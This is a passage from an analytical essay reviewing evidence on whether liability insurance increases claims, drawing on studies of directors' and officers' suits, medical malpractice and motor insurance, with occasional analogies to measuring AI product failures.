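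Donelson and colleagues then applied the higher New York dismissal rate to a wider set of American companies. They estimate that if every state had required disclosure, investors would have filed another 160 to 260 weak suits over the 13 years, or 12 to 20 a year. Those extra suits would equal 12–19% of all securities class actions in the period.

This is the best evidence in the group that some lawyers choose targets partly by their insurance. But companies on both sides of the comparison had insurance, and Donelson and colleagues measured only the effect of making its price visible. The 12–19% therefore doesn't show how many suits would disappear if companies had no insurance at all. That number could be much larger, because a lawyer outside New York already assumes that a public company has a policy.

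The three researchers point out that lawyers can also read a high premium in two ways, as a sign of a high policy limit and as a sign that an insurer who has examined the company thinks it risky. A lawyer who sues because of the apparent risk is using the premium as a clue to misconduct. The high dismissal rate is evidence against this second explanation, because a good clue should have led to stronger cases, but lawyers may have relied too much on a poor one.

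A dismissed suit is not always groundless. American law requires investors who allege fraud to set out detailed facts before they can obtain the company's internal documents, so a court may dismiss a true accusation for lack of detail. Donelson and colleagues call dismissed cases "nonmeritorious", which is reasonable shorthand across hundreds of suits but unreliable for any single suit.

The national projection is the weakest part because it does not account for suits that move from one company to another. A published premium in New York may draw a lawyer away from a company elsewhere whose premium is secret. If every company published its premium, some of that switching would cancel out. The researchers also worry that lawyers will pass over sound cases for weak ones that pay better. To the extent that happens, disclosure changes which suits lawyers file more than how many.

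### How the people involved describe it

For *How the Merits Matter* (2009), Baker and Griffith interviewed plaintiffs' and defence lawyers, insurers' claims managers, brokers, mediators and expert witnesses about how securities suits settle. They concluded that settlements are influenced by the amount and structure of the D&O insurance as well as by some factors related to merit. Courts almost never decide these cases in full, and every claim that survives the motions stage ends in a payment. Siegelman and Parchomovsky quote a plaintiffs' lawyer from the study who joked that a company could avoid securities suits by buying very little D&O insurance. Baker and Griffith took the joke to mean that lawyers sue for the insurance.

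Core explains why these cases settle so readily. D&O policies don't cover bad faith, but the exclusion applies only if a court finds bad faith or the director admits it, so directors can keep their cover by settling instead of risking it at trial. The insurer may have to pay more than the policy limit if it refuses a reasonable offer and then loses. Baker and Griffith describe plaintiffs and defendants working together to press the insurer to pay. Squire (2012), another legal scholar, argues that insurers' duty to contribute to settlements overcompensates plaintiffs and so encourages doubtful suits. A settlement in these cases is therefore weak evidence of wrongdoing.

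Insurance appears to play a smaller role in the settlement figures than in the interviews. Donelson, Hopkins and Yust, in *The Role of Directors' and Officers' Insurance in Securities Fraud Class Action Settlements*, found that estimated damages and the strength of the case mattered more than the insurance. Policy limits were related to settlement size only in the weakest cases, those with no accounting allegations or no large institution leading the plaintiffs. The three researchers judged most settlements to be deserved. The interviewees may still be right about motives, since Baker and Griffith caution in their 2007 article that such research can't establish how common a practice is. Together with the New York result, the settlement figures suggest that D&O insurance matters most in weak cases.

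Baker and Griffith want companies to disclose their insurance and settlement terms, so that the parties to a suit can see what similar cases were worth. But Donelson and colleagues think disclosure invites weak suits, and note that the body that sets American accounting standards dropped a plan for fuller disclosure of litigation risks after companies raised this concern. Disclosure might both improve the settlement of existing suits and attract new ones.

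### A yardstick for the evidence on injuries

None of the D&O researchers had a list of directors' misconduct that included the cases nobody sued over. A convincing study needs a count of harms made independently of claims, because otherwise researchers can't tell whether policyholders were more careless or claimants were more eager to sue. Such a count is at least possible for injuries, since doctors can review hospital files and police officers record crashes.

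The amount of insurance should also change for a reason that neither side chose, such as a new law raising the minimum cover. Researchers can then compare the affected defendants with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the change. The next best method is to follow the same defendants for years. Boyer and Tennyson (2015), in *Directors' and Officers' Liability Insurance, Corporate Risk and Risk Taking*, did this for Canadian companies from 1996 to 2005 and adjusted statistically for the decision to insure, though no adjustment can fully account for what an underwriter learns in a meeting. Comparisons based on new laws can also mislead, since legislators may act because claims are already rising, or change the rules on fault at the same time.

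If lawyers learn the policy limit only after filing, a higher limit may change which cases they continue and how much they demand without changing how many suits they file. Researchers should therefore count first demands, suits and payments separately. Estimates from one setting also may not apply to another, because insuring a previously uninsured defendant with no money should have a larger effect than raising the limit for a rich hospital.

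To judge whether the extra claims have merit, someone who doesn't know about the insurance should review the evidence. Dismissals and settlements are less reliable tests, because courts dismiss some valid claims and defendants settle some weak ones.

Finally, the count has to include claims against every defendant the injured person might have pursued, so that a claim redirected from one defendant to another doesn't look like an additional one.

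## Evidence from medical malpractice

Malpractice researchers can count harms independently of legal claims, which researchers studying company directors could not do. Doctors with no stake in a lawsuit can read a sample of hospital files, decide which patients were injured by negligence, and then check which of those patients made a claim.

### Injuries that never became claims

As part of the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) matched the records of a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York in 1984 with the state's malpractice claims. Negligence had injured 280 of these patients, eight of whom had filed claims. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, they estimated that 1.53% of patients injured by negligence had filed claims.

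They also estimated that the state had 27,179 negligent injuries and 3,570 claims, or 7.6 injuries per claim. Dividing claims by injuries gives about 13%, which is more than eight times the share of negligently injured patients who filed claims. The figure is too high because most claims in the sample came from patients who, in the reviewers' judgment, had not been injured by negligence. Dividing a count of AI lawsuits by a separate count of AI failures, without linking the cases, risks the same mistake.

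Studdert, Thomas and colleagues (2000), in *Negligent Care and Malpractice Claiming Behavior in Utah and Colorado*, repeated the exercise in two less litigious states. Nurses screened 14,700 hospital records from 1992. Physicians then rated, on a six-point scale, their confidence that treatment had caused an injury and that the treatment was negligent, and a score of four ("more likely than not") was enough. They found 161 negligent injuries, of which four led to a claim, so 97% of the victims did not file one. The claims data came from insurers that wrote about 80% of Utah's malpractice policies and 90% of Colorado's, so the researchers would have missed claims against uninsured doctors. Even if they missed half of all claims, 95% of the victims did not file one.

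An earlier Californian study counted injuries in 1974 but did not follow the patients. Danzon (1991), in *Liability for Medical Malpractice*, compared its results with later claims and concluded that at most one in ten victims of negligence had filed a claim. The first three rows below come from Studdert and colleagues' comparison of the four states, and the last is the first row divided by the second.

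| | California, 1970s | New York, 1984 | Utah, 1992 | Colorado, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent injuries per 100 hospital stays | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Negligent injuries per claim | 10.0 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 6.7 |
| Claims per 100 doctors per year | 17.4 | 14.0 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| Claims per 1,000 hospital stays | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

Negligence was about equally common in all four states, yet California had more than twice as many claims per doctor as Utah. California ranked as the most dangerous state by that measure but the safest by claims per hospital stay. Neither ranking is very reliable, because the data come from different years and some claims arose outside hospitals. But the reversal shows that a ranking can depend heavily on the measure of exposure. Counting AI failures involves the same choice, since they can be counted per company, per user or per conversation.

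Hospital files also miss some injuries. *An alternative strategy for studying adverse events in medical care* (1997) is the study that Siegelman and Parchomovsky cite, in which only 13 of 1,047 patients claimed. It used what staff said about adverse events at routine meetings in three units of a large teaching hospital, rather than files. It found that 18% of the patients had suffered a serious adverse event, whereas the New York reviewers had found an adverse event of any kind in only 3.7% of hospital stays. The two studies defined harm differently, and a large teaching hospital may treat sicker patients, but part of the gap is probably due to mistakes that staff discussed but never wrote down. If files miss many injuries, the true claiming rate for negligence is even lower than the 1.5% and 2.5% that the record reviews found.

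In Colorado, victims of negligence who never claimed were on average 19 years older than the people who sued. They were also more likely to be on Medicare or Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, and to have only a minor disability. Danzon (1984), in *The Frequency and Severity of Medical Malpractice Claims*, estimated that a negligently injured patient over 65 was about a quarter as likely to claim as a younger one. She attributed this to smaller awards, since a retired patient has no wages to lose. Old and young patients are often treated by the same insured doctors, so a claim requires both a defendant who can pay and an injury worth enough money to interest a lawyer.

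### Claims that reviewers thought unfounded

Studdert and colleagues matched 18 claims to their sample. Reviewers found no negligence in 14 of them and no injury from treatment in ten. The results were similar in New York, where the Harvard reviewers found no medical injury in 26 of the 51 claims they traced, according to *Harvard Study Continues to Distort Healthcare Quality Debate*, a critique from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company.

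*Medical malpractice as an epidemiological problem* explains why these figures don't prove that patients sue almost at random. Negligent injury is rare, and even a fairly good test for a rare condition produces many false positives. In Utah and Colorado, four of the 161 negligently injured patients claimed (2.5%), as did 14 of the other 14,539 (about 0.1%). Negligently injured patients were therefore some 26 times as likely to claim as the others, but most claims were still unfounded because the other patients outnumbered them 90 to one.

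The same could easily happen with AI products that people use many millions of times a day. Most complaints about such a product could be mistaken even if the people it harms are far more likely to complain than the people it doesn't harm.

Studdert also led *Claims, errors, and compensation payments in medical malpractice litigation* (2006), which started from claims instead of injuries. Trained physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five liability insurers. They found no verifiable injury in 3% and no error in another 37%, leaving about 60% with an injury caused by a mistake. The equivalent figure in the Utah and Colorado study was 22%. That study had only 18 claims, so chance could explain some of the difference, but not all of it, because its margin of error puts the share of claims with negligence at 44% or less. The other likely reasons are that "error" is a looser standard than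 negligence and that an insurer's file contains evidence from the dispute, such as expert opinions, which a hospital record lacks. Estimates of how many claims are unfounded therefore depend heavily on which records the reviewers read.

The 2006 study also offers evidence on whether insurers are easy targets. According to a summary by the Credentialing Resource Center, a trade publisher, insurers paid nothing on sound claims in 16% of cases and paid on claims without error or injury in 10.4%, so their mistakes favoured themselves more often than claimants. *Over half of compensation for medical malpractice claims goes toward administrative expenses*, a US government summary, puts the average payment at $313,205 when there was no error or injury and $521,560 when there was an error. A database of paid claims would therefore leave out patients with sound cases who got nothing and include some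 who had not been harmed by an error.

### What Texas insurers paid

These studies don't show whether insurance leads to claims, because nearly all the doctors in them were insured. How the amount of insurance matters can be studied more closely in Texas, where insurers have had to report each paid claim above a threshold, along with the policy limit, since 1988.

Silver, Hyman and colleagues (2015), in *Policy Limits, Payouts, and Blood Money*, analysed 12,383 large paid claims against Texas physicians that closed between 1988 and 2005. In 98.5% of them, the patient received no more than the limit of the doctor's main policy. In 16%, the payment fell within 5% of the limit, and most of those payments matched it exactly. Among claims on policies of $250,000 or less, 38% ended at the limit, compared with 4.2% for policies above $1 million.

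Policy limits also constrained what patients collected after jury verdicts. Patients who won at trial collected 87% of the part of a verdict that fell within the limit and only 15% of the part above it. Excluding deductibles, doctors paid out of their own pockets in 77 cases over 18 years, in a state with about 28,000 practising physicians. Those payments averaged a little more than $30 per physician per year.

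This is strong evidence that insurance determines how much patients collect, but the evidence on claim frequency is thinner. Plaintiffs' lawyers told Silver and colleagues that they routinely turn away patients whose doctors have low limits. That supports the account in which lawyers choose cases by how much they can collect, but it comes from conversations, and nobody counted the patients they refused.

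Texas's records can't provide that count because they contain only claims that an insurer paid. They omit patients whose lawyers refused the case because the doctor had only a $100,000 policy, and patients whose uninsured doctors paid nothing. Silver and colleagues say they can't directly test what happens without insurance, though they believe patients would recover far less.

Shrinking policies offer an indirect test of whether insurance affects how often patients sue. Many Texas doctors kept the same policy limit for years while prices rose, and between 1986 and 2003 the average limit fell by 58% after inflation. For doctors facing claims over injuries to newborns, it fell by 68%. Silver and colleagues suggest that smaller policies made suits less profitable and might help explain a nationwide fall in claims.

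The early figures don't show paid claims falling along with insurance limits. *Physicians' Insurance Limits and Malpractice Payments* (Zeiler, Silver and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average limit was 40% lower in real terms on claims closed in 1993 than on those closed in 1990, yet the number of paid claims per 100 doctors rose from 2.70 to 2.77. A paid claim typically closes about four years after the injury, so three years is too short to show whether lower limits reduce claims. Lawyers may also care little about limits until the limits fall below the value of a typical case.

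Some insurers have acted as if policy limits mattered. Silver and colleagues cite an industry history in which one company cut the largest policy it would sell around Chicago from $1 million to $200,000 in 1985, hoping to slow the growth in claim size. A New York insurer resisted selling limits above $1 million for about a decade because it thought they would only raise awards. Both companies worried more about the size of claims than their number.

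### Blood money

Lawyers could in principle go after a doctor's house and savings once the insurance runs out. In a 2001 article, Tom Baker argued that they hold back because they share a norm against taking "blood money". He said they make exceptions only for defendants who behaved outrageously, for example by driving drunk, or who deliberately bought too little insurance.

Silver and colleagues doubt that the norm has much effect in malpractice cases, because greed alone would produce the same restraint. In their example, an insurer offers the full $500,000 limit and the doctor has another $250,000 that a court could reach. The patient must release the doctor to get the insurer's money. Giving up a guaranteed $500,000 to pursue $750,000 pays off on average only if the chance of winning is above 67%.

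The lawyer has even less reason to go to trial. Suppose she gets a third of the recovery and a trial would cost her $50,000. She can take about $167,000 now or go to trial for a chance at $250,000, minus costs, and she needs about an 87% chance of winning to prefer trial. Silver and colleagues also cite research in which 61% of plaintiffs who rejected the defendant's final offer would have done better to accept it.

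Texas may be an unusually good place to protect assets. Baker and two co-authors point out that the state lets debtors keep their homes, regardless of the homes' value. Silver and colleagues reply that many other states also shield debtors, and that doctors elsewhere can put wealth into trusts.

The two explanations differ only in what they predict for uninsured doctors. A doctor who deliberately goes without insurance falls under Baker's exception, so the norm would not protect him. If lawyers choose defendants by how much they can collect, he should be a poor target. With $250,000 of reachable assets and the same $50,000 cost, the lawyer needs a 60% chance of winning to break even, compared with 30% against a doctor with a $500,000 policy. If the doctor has put all his assets in somebody else's name, the lawyer would lose money even with a certain win.

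### Florida's uninsured doctors

Florida lets doctors practise without malpractice insurance, known in the trade as "going bare". Claims Journal (2004) reported that more than 3,000 doctors there had done so. One, a surgeon, said that he was a pauper on paper and that his wife owned everything. By 2019, the number was almost 6,900, according to a USA TODAY investigation.

Kwiatkowski and Perez Sanchez, two of the reporters on that investigation, said in an online question-and-answer session that few lawyers will take a case against an uninsured doctor because the money is hard to collect. A doctor who loses, they said, can file for bankruptcy and leave the patient with very little. This fits the economic explanation better than the one based on a norm. Florida doctors must tell patients that they are uninsured, but the notice can be one sheet in a stack of forms. Orr, writing in a South Florida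 trade paper, mentions fewer lawsuits as a possible advantage of practicing without insurance.

A proper test would compare the number of claims per doctor among insured and uninsured doctors, ideally in the same specialty. Nobody seems to have published one. The closest attempt is *Are Florida physicians substituting bankruptcy protection for private malpractice insurance?* (Crain, 2007), a master's thesis at Washington State University. Its model treats bankruptcy as a free form of insurance. A doctor who can escape part of a large judgment by going bankrupt has little reason to pay premiums that reflect the whole of it. The model predicts a lower expected value of claims for uninsured doctors, but Florida's claims data did not significantly support this.

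That null result is weak evidence against a claimant response, because Crain tested the value of claims and the argument about lawyers mainly concerns the number of claims. If lawyers accept cases against uninsured doctors only when the doctor has visible wealth, those claims could be as large as claims against insured doctors, even though most of the patients injured by uninsured doctors would be missing from the data.

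USA TODAY did find that regulators had disciplined the uninsured doctors 44% more often over the previous decade, according to the trade magazine Plastic Surgery Practice. If discipline reflects harm, the uninsured are more dangerous, which is the opposite of the usual pattern of adverse selection. The most likely reason is that insurers turn some doctors away. Silver and colleagues describe some insurers that accept only doctors with spotless records, and others that cover the doctors they reject for as much as five times the usual premium. Doctors with bad histories may go uninsured because they can't afford that coverage.

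The 44% has several other possible explanations, though. Kwiatkowski and Perez Sanchez found that plastic surgeons, neurosurgeons and obstetricians were the most likely to practise without insurance, and those specialties carry unusual risks regardless of the doctor. Patients who can't find a lawyer may complain to the state instead, which would raise the discipline rate without any extra harm. Insurance Journal (2014) reports that Georgia's medical board had sanctioned 113 of 2,536 uninsured doctors, about one in 22, but that proportion means little without the rate for insured doctors.

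Discipline is also a poor measure of harm in general. WLRN (2017), a Florida broadcaster, found 29 doctors in the state with at least six claims each paid by insurers since 2000, and most had no disciplinary record. Insurers had paid 14 claims against one surgeon, including claims over six patients who died during or after surgery, and the state had disciplined him once, with a fine. As WLRN says, either insurers were paying groundless claims or the state was failing to act.

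Still, if these doctors do cause more harm than average, as the discipline figures indicate, and face fewer claims because lawyers avoid suing them, Florida may be a real example of the judgment-proof problem.

### Damage caps

Many American states have passed laws that reduce what a malpractice plaintiff can collect. These laws work somewhat like an experiment, because they immediately lower the value of a claim while the number of injuries in the following months should stay about the same. If claims fall, that suggests that people respond to the money available, which is also how insurance would attract claims.

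The best-known reform is a cap on damages, usually on compensation for pain and suffering. Danzon's 1991 article reports that by 1985 caps had reduced the average payment by 23%. She did not expect caps to reduce the number of claims, because they affect only the few cases with very large awards.

A less famous reform is more informative because it affects ordinary cases as well as very large ones. Some states began to subtract from the award whatever the patient had already received from other sources, such as health insurance. This "collateral source offset" reduced the average payment by 18% and the number of claims by 14%. Danzon thinks people filed fewer claims because they expected less money. Evidence from workers' compensation supports this explanation, since more employees claim for workplace injuries when benefits are higher.

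This is the best evidence in medicine that the number of claims depends on what claimants can collect, but like all comparisons between states, it is weakened by the fact that legislatures choose when to act. The most striking result in Danzon's 1984 article is that states that had adopted four doctrines favourable to plaintiffs by 1970 had 53% more claims per person in 1975–78 than states with none. One of the four abolished the immunity of charitable hospitals, which gave patients a new defendant to sue, but the rule that doctors must tell patients about risks had the largest effect. Danzon thought the 53% figure was probably too high for a similar reason, because the states that adopted the doctrines may already have had more claims for other reasons.

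Texas capped damages for pain and suffering in September 2003. Silver and colleagues count an average of 837 large paid malpractice cases per year from 1988 to 2005, including cases against hospitals, and 506 per year after the reform. The cap can't have caused all of this 40% fall.

The same legislation brought in other restrictions on lawsuits. Texas doctors had also begun buying much smaller policies in 2002 and 2003, after premiums rose. The count includes only cases that paid at least about $46,000 in 2010 dollars, so it leaves out a case that would once have settled for $60,000 and now settles for $40,000, although the patient still claimed. The period before 2003 was not a clean baseline either, because Texas had already passed reforms in 1995, including penalties for frivolous suits and a tighter cap on punitive damages (Silver, Zeiler and colleagues, 2008, *Malpractice Payouts and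 Malpractice Insurance*).

The most serious problem is that claims were also falling in other states. A 2013 study by Myungho Paik, Bernard Black and David Hyman, which Silver and colleagues cite, found that malpractice filings had decreased in every state, including those without caps or other reforms. So the Texas cap caused at most the part of the decline that would not have happened anyway. Even that part could understate the drop in the share of injuries that led to claims, because injuries may have risen if doctors took less care once lawsuits became less of a threat.

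Estimates from caps and offsets probably understate the effect on claims when a doctor drops his insurance altogether. A cap removes part of the money a plaintiff can collect in some cases, whereas going without insurance can remove nearly all of it in every case, as with the surgeon whose wife owned everything.

### Claims over time

Malpractice claims have risen and fallen in ways that changes in the injury rate are unlikely to explain. Danzon reports that claims per 100 American doctors grew about 10% a year between 1975 and 1985, and that changes in the law and in medical practice account for only part of the growth. Claims grew just as fast in Canada and Britain, where lawyers could not work for contingency fees. She also found that the average state had 38% fewer closed claims per person in 1978 than in 1975.

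Recent totals are hard to interpret. *Florida Malpractice Claims, Defending Yourself in the Sunshine State*, from Indigo, a company that sells malpractice cover, uses a federal register of malpractice payments to report 1,223 paid claims in Florida in 2025. Indigo's *Malpractice Insurance for Doctors* cites figures that the American Medical Association released in April 2026 on how often doctors get sued, and stresses the finding that the risk builds up over a career. But the share of doctors who have ever been sued can stay high for decades after claims start to fall, because a suit from 1995 still counts.

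Florida's figure of 1,223 has a different problem because it includes only claims that led to a payment. It could fall because doctors in the state became more careful, or because more of them dropped their insurance.

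## Evidence from motor accidents

Malpractice researchers need panels of doctors to count injuries without relying on claims. Motor insurers can use vehicle damage as a cheaper substitute, because a crash that hurts people nearly always damages a vehicle too. The driver at fault may face a property-damage claim for the other car and a bodily-injury claim from each person inside it. Vehicle damage is easy to photograph, and a garage can price the repair. But whiplash does not show up on an X-ray, so the insurer has to rely largely on what the claimant told a doctor.

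Damage claims therefore give a rough count of crashes. Dividing injury claims by damage claims shows how readily people claim for injuries after similar crashes. Hoyt, Mustard and Powell defend a ratio of this kind in *The Effectiveness of State Legislation in Mitigating Moral Hazard* (2004). They note one exception, pedestrians, who account for only a small fraction of injury losses. Researchers who compare driverless cars with human drivers use the same two kinds of claim.

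Take an invented town with 10,000 insured cars.

| | Damage claims | Injury claims | Injury claims per 100 damage claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 400 | 120 | 30 |
| Year 2 | 360 | 144 | 40 |

Injury claims rose 20% although crashes fell by a tenth, so anyone who saw only the claims would think the roads had become more dangerous. At the Year 1 ratio of injury claims to crashes, 360 crashes would have led to 108 claims, 12 fewer than in Year 1. The higher ratio added 36 claims.

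Those 36 claims may be genuine. People who used to put up with a sore neck may have started calling lawyers, or the crashes may have been more violent. Drivers may also have begun paying for small dents themselves to keep their premiums down, which would raise the ratio even if people were no more likely to claim for injuries.

Staged crashes inflate the counts of both damage and injury claims, because the cars are really damaged even if no one is hurt. The Insurance Information Institute, in *No-Fault Insurance Fraud in New York State is Ramping Up Premiums* (2010), reports that organisers usually recruit two to four passengers per crash. A staged crash with three passengers adds one damage claim and three injury claims, which raises the ratio of injury claims to damage claims and makes the roads look slightly more dangerous than they are.

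### Fewer crashes and more injury claims

The United States saw a pattern similar to the one in the invented town. According to Insurance Journal (2000), the Insurance Research Council, which insurers fund, found that accidents became significantly less frequent between 1980 and 1998 while injury claims rose 33%. In California, insurers received 4.41 damage claims and 1.74 injury claims per 100 insured cars, or about 39 injury claims for every 100 damage claims. The state ranked eleventh in the country for accidents and sixth for injury claims.

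Dividing injury claims by damage claims also matters when comparing places. Insurance Journal (2004) reported that San Francisco had 5.29 damage claims per 100 insured cars from 1998 to 2000, and an average of three accidents for every one in rural Modoc County. San Franciscans would therefore make more injury claims than people in Modoc County even if both groups were equally likely to claim after an accident.

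Costs diverged in the same way. Cummins and Weiss (1992) report in *Regulation and the Automobile Insurance Crisis* that between 1984 and 1989 the cost of injury liability claims per insured car grew 10.3% a year and the cost of damage claims 6.4%. Over five years, those rates raise injury costs by about a fifth relative to damage costs. Medical inflation explains only part of the increase, because injury costs rose faster than medical prices.

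Hoyt and colleagues tracked a similar cost ratio for all types of injury insurance from 1988 to 1999. It rose about 27% by 1992, then fell to about a fifth below its 1988 level by 1999. Injuries per crash are unlikely to have changed that much in 11 years, so much of the movement probably came from changes in claiming, medical costs or both.

The fall coincided with the passage of 124 anti-fraud laws in 43 states. Hoyt and colleagues found lower ratios where states required insurers to investigate fraud, made fraud a felony, or reported convicted doctors and lawyers to their licensing bodies, but the ratio rose in states that required insurers to report suspected fraud to the authorities. They suggest that insurers may have handed over cases they would have pursued more effectively themselves. They treat the ratio as a measure of fraud, but it would also rise if more people claimed for real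 injuries.

### Attitudes toward padding a claim

In 1996, J. David Cummins and Sharon Tennyson tried to explain why the ratio of injury claims to damage claims differs between states, using a survey of how acceptable people found various kinds of dishonesty in insurance claims. According to Hoyt and colleagues, the ratio was higher in states where people were more tolerant of such dishonesty. Kerr (2021), in *A replication study of moral hazard in bodily injury liability auto insurance*, explains that the survey answers stand in for the psychological cost of filing a fraudulent claim.

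Cummins and Tennyson called this moral hazard, but they studied the behaviour of claimants, so it is evidence of a claimant response. The evidence also comes from comparing states, and attitudes may result from claiming habits as well as cause them. Someone whose neighbours all collected for whiplash may come to see nothing wrong with doing the same.

The study shows that the same insurance cover can bring very different numbers of claims in different places. Two regions could use identical AI products that fail equally often, and one could still report far more injuries because people there have fewer scruples about claiming. The study doesn't show what happens when insurance is introduced or withdrawn, because most drivers in every state had it.

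### How many injuries were excessive

In the RAND study *How Big Is the Price Tag for Excess Auto Injury Claims?*, Carroll, Abrahamse and Vaiana (1996) compared "soft" injuries, such as sprains, with "hard" ones that a doctor can verify, such as fractures. Their data came from the late 1980s, when American states had three main systems for compensating crash victims.

In most states, an injured person could sue the driver at fault for medical costs and for pain and suffering. Insurers usually calculated the payment for pain and suffering as a multiple of the medical costs. If the multiple was three, an extra $1,000 of physiotherapy would add $3,000 for pain and suffering, so claimants had a strong reason to continue treatment. Eleven states had no-fault systems, in which each person's own insurer paid the medical bills, and allowed claims for pain and suffering only if those bills exceeded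 a dollar threshold. Michigan, New York and Florida limited such claims to a list of mostly serious injuries.

Someone with a sprain in Michigan or New York therefore had little to gain by exaggerating it. Both states also had generous cover with no deductible, so people with real sprains had no financial reason to go without treatment. Carroll and colleagues took the ratio of soft to hard injury claims in those two states as the true ratio and treated any soft claims above it as excess. If the true ratio were two to one and another state had three soft claims per hard claim, a third of that state's soft claims would be excess.

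Of the 36 states with ordinary lawsuits, 35 were above the baseline, as were ten of the 11 with dollar thresholds. The 18 highest ratios were all in lawsuit states. The most persuasive evidence came from Hawaii, where medical bills for soft injuries peaked just above the dollar threshold for a larger payment. Few bills for soft injuries in New York were that large. Genuine sprains seem unlikely to cost slightly more than the threshold so often.

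Carroll and colleagues estimated that 34–40% of the medical costs claimed after car accidents were excess, which would have added $13–16 billion to American insurance bills in 1994, or about $100 per policy. They counted staged accidents, invented injuries and excessive treatment of real ones, so the figure is not an estimate of criminal fraud. A follow-up, *The Frequency of Excess Auto Personal Injury Claims* (2002), estimated that about 42% of soft-injury claims in the lawsuit and dollar-threshold states were for nonexistent or pre-existing injuries.

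MPA Media, which publishes for chiropractors, criticized RAND's original 1995 report for giving no details of its database. It also pointed out that corporations and trade associations help fund the RAND institute that produced the report. Chiropractors also have an interest, since they earn much of their income from treating soft injuries, but readers do need to know how researchers chose the claims they studied.

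The baseline is a bigger problem. No-fault insurance pays everyone hurt in a crash, including a driver who hits a tree, but a lawsuit requires somebody else to blame. If the two groups tend to suffer different injuries, the ratio would differ between the systems even if nobody exaggerated. If some sprains in New York were also invented, the estimate of excess is too low.

RAND researchers later found that no-fault had not kept costs down. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that injury costs were 12% higher under no-fault than under the lawsuit system in 1987 and 73% higher by 2004. No-fault took cases out of the courts as intended, but medical claims rose sharply, so lawsuit counts would have fallen while insurers' costs grew.

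### Road deaths and the effect on driving

The evidence so far takes the number of crashes as given, but insurance may also cause crashes by making drivers less careful. This moral hazard is an alternative to claimant response as an explanation for extra claims. Road deaths are a good way to test for it because the police count them whether or not anyone claims, and claimants cannot exaggerate them.

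Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, studied all 50 states and Washington, D.C., from 1970 to 1998. The number of states requiring drivers to have insurance grew from 22 in 1975 to 45 in 1997. Simply comparing deaths with the share of uninsured drivers could mislead, because drivers who go without insurance may be unusual in other ways. Cohen and Dehejia therefore used the new laws as a source of changes in insurance coverage that drivers had not chosen, a method called instrumental variables.

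Making insurance compulsory reduced the share of uninsured drivers by an estimated 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9%. Each percentage-point reduction led to an estimated 2% more traffic deaths. Together, these estimates imply that a typical mandate would raise deaths by about 5%.

The evidence on how compulsory insurance laws affected total deaths is less clear. In Cohen and Dehejia's basic analysis, deaths fell slightly after states made insurance compulsory, though the change was not statistically significant. The mandates were associated with significantly more deaths only when they also accounted for how states enforced the laws. They argue that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful because they were now breaking the law, which would partly hide the effect on the newly insured. That is plausible, but the uncertainty about the laws' total effect makes the estimate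 of their effect through insurance less convincing. When they looked only at the four years around each law, the effect of uninsured drivers had the same sign but was no longer significant, perhaps because they lost two thirds of their observations.

The Insurance Research Council estimates the share of uninsured drivers from the ratio of claims for injuries caused by uninsured drivers to claims for injuries caused by insured drivers. If people began claiming more readily against insured drivers, this estimate would fall even if the share of drivers without insurance stayed the same.

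Cohen and Dehejia also found that no-fault laws raised deaths by about 6%, or 2,400 to 3,200 a year. They attribute this to drivers facing less liability for the harm they cause. Some earlier researchers had found that no-fault increased deaths, some that it reduced them, and some that it made no significant difference. Most had not separated its effect from that of compulsory insurance, which many states adopted at the same time. *On the road again*, which covers American states from 1982 to 2006, links higher compulsory policy limits to more road deaths.

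If insurance does make driving more dangerous, some of the extra claims reflect extra harm. A researcher who adjusted the figures as if all the extra claims came from claimants' response to insurance would underestimate the harm.

### New York's no-fault clinics

New York, one of the two states RAND used as its baseline for honest claiming, later became the best-known example of alleged insurance fraud. Its no-fault insurance pays up to $50,000 per person for medical and other costs. Siegelman and Parchomovsky quote a federal indictment accusing clinics of billing insurers for treatment that patients didn't need or never received. Recruiters allegedly earned $2,000 to $3,000 for each patient they brought in.

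This isn't strictly liability insurance, because each person claims from their own insurer. It still illustrates how people other than the policyholder, many of whom sent the medical bills, respond to insurance money.

Siegelman and Parchomovsky cite an industry estimate that no-fault fraud cost $230–240 million in 2009, and compare it with the $1.6 billion of losses that insurers incurred on this cover, which gives the widely repeated figure of 15%. Opponents say this is double the true share, and base their own calculation on numbers that the Insurance Information Institute itself published. The table below shows both calculations, with the number of claims in the first row worked out from the institute's total.

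| | Claims counted | Cost per claim | Total | Share of 2009 losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance Information Institute | About 147,000 (all claims) | $1,561 (extra cost from fraud) | $229 million | 14% |
| Critics | 13,433 (reported as suspicious) | $8,690 (average for all claims) | About $116 million | 7% |

The critics' figure is too high if some of the reported claims were honest and too low if insurers missed some fraud. The critics also calculated it as if a suspicious claim cost the same as an average one, although a clinic set up to defraud insurers would presumably bill for more. The institute's figure depends entirely on the $1,561, and Siegelman and Parchomovsky could not find details of how the institute calculated its estimate. They note that even 7% of losses would not be trivial.

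The institute describes the $1,561 as 22% of each claim, but it is 18% of the $8,690 average and 22% of what the average would have been without the fraud. The $241 million at the top of the range was the institute's forecast for 2010. *No-Fault Auto Insurance Fraud* (2011), a New York State Senate notice for a public hearing, presented that amount as what fraud had cost in the previous year. People who repeat a figure for harm can easily leave out its assumptions in this way.

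The dispute continues. In February 2026, Tom Stebbins testified for a group that lobbies for restrictions on lawsuits, supporting the governor's latest proposals against motor insurance fraud (Stebbins, *Testimony of Tom Stebbins*, 2026).

### Million-dollar limits in ride-hailing

Ride-hailing comes closest to an experiment on policy limits. When a driver with little or no insurance hits an Uber, the people in the Uber could normally collect little, because the driver can't pay a judgment. Many states require the company to carry uninsured and underinsured motorist cover, which pays what the other driver cannot. New York sets the limit at $1.25 million, and BRG's *Analysis of the Economic Effects of New Jersey Statute 39:5H-10* (2025) gives $1.5 million for New Jersey. This cover greatly increases what an injured person can collect, although, like no-fault cover, it isn't liability insurance.

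California chose $1 million in a 2014 law. According to the California Legislature's analysis of a later bill, ride-hailing was then so new that nobody had the data to work out a suitable limit, and the figure came from negotiations. This helps researchers because it means legislators weren't responding to a surge in ride-hailing claims.

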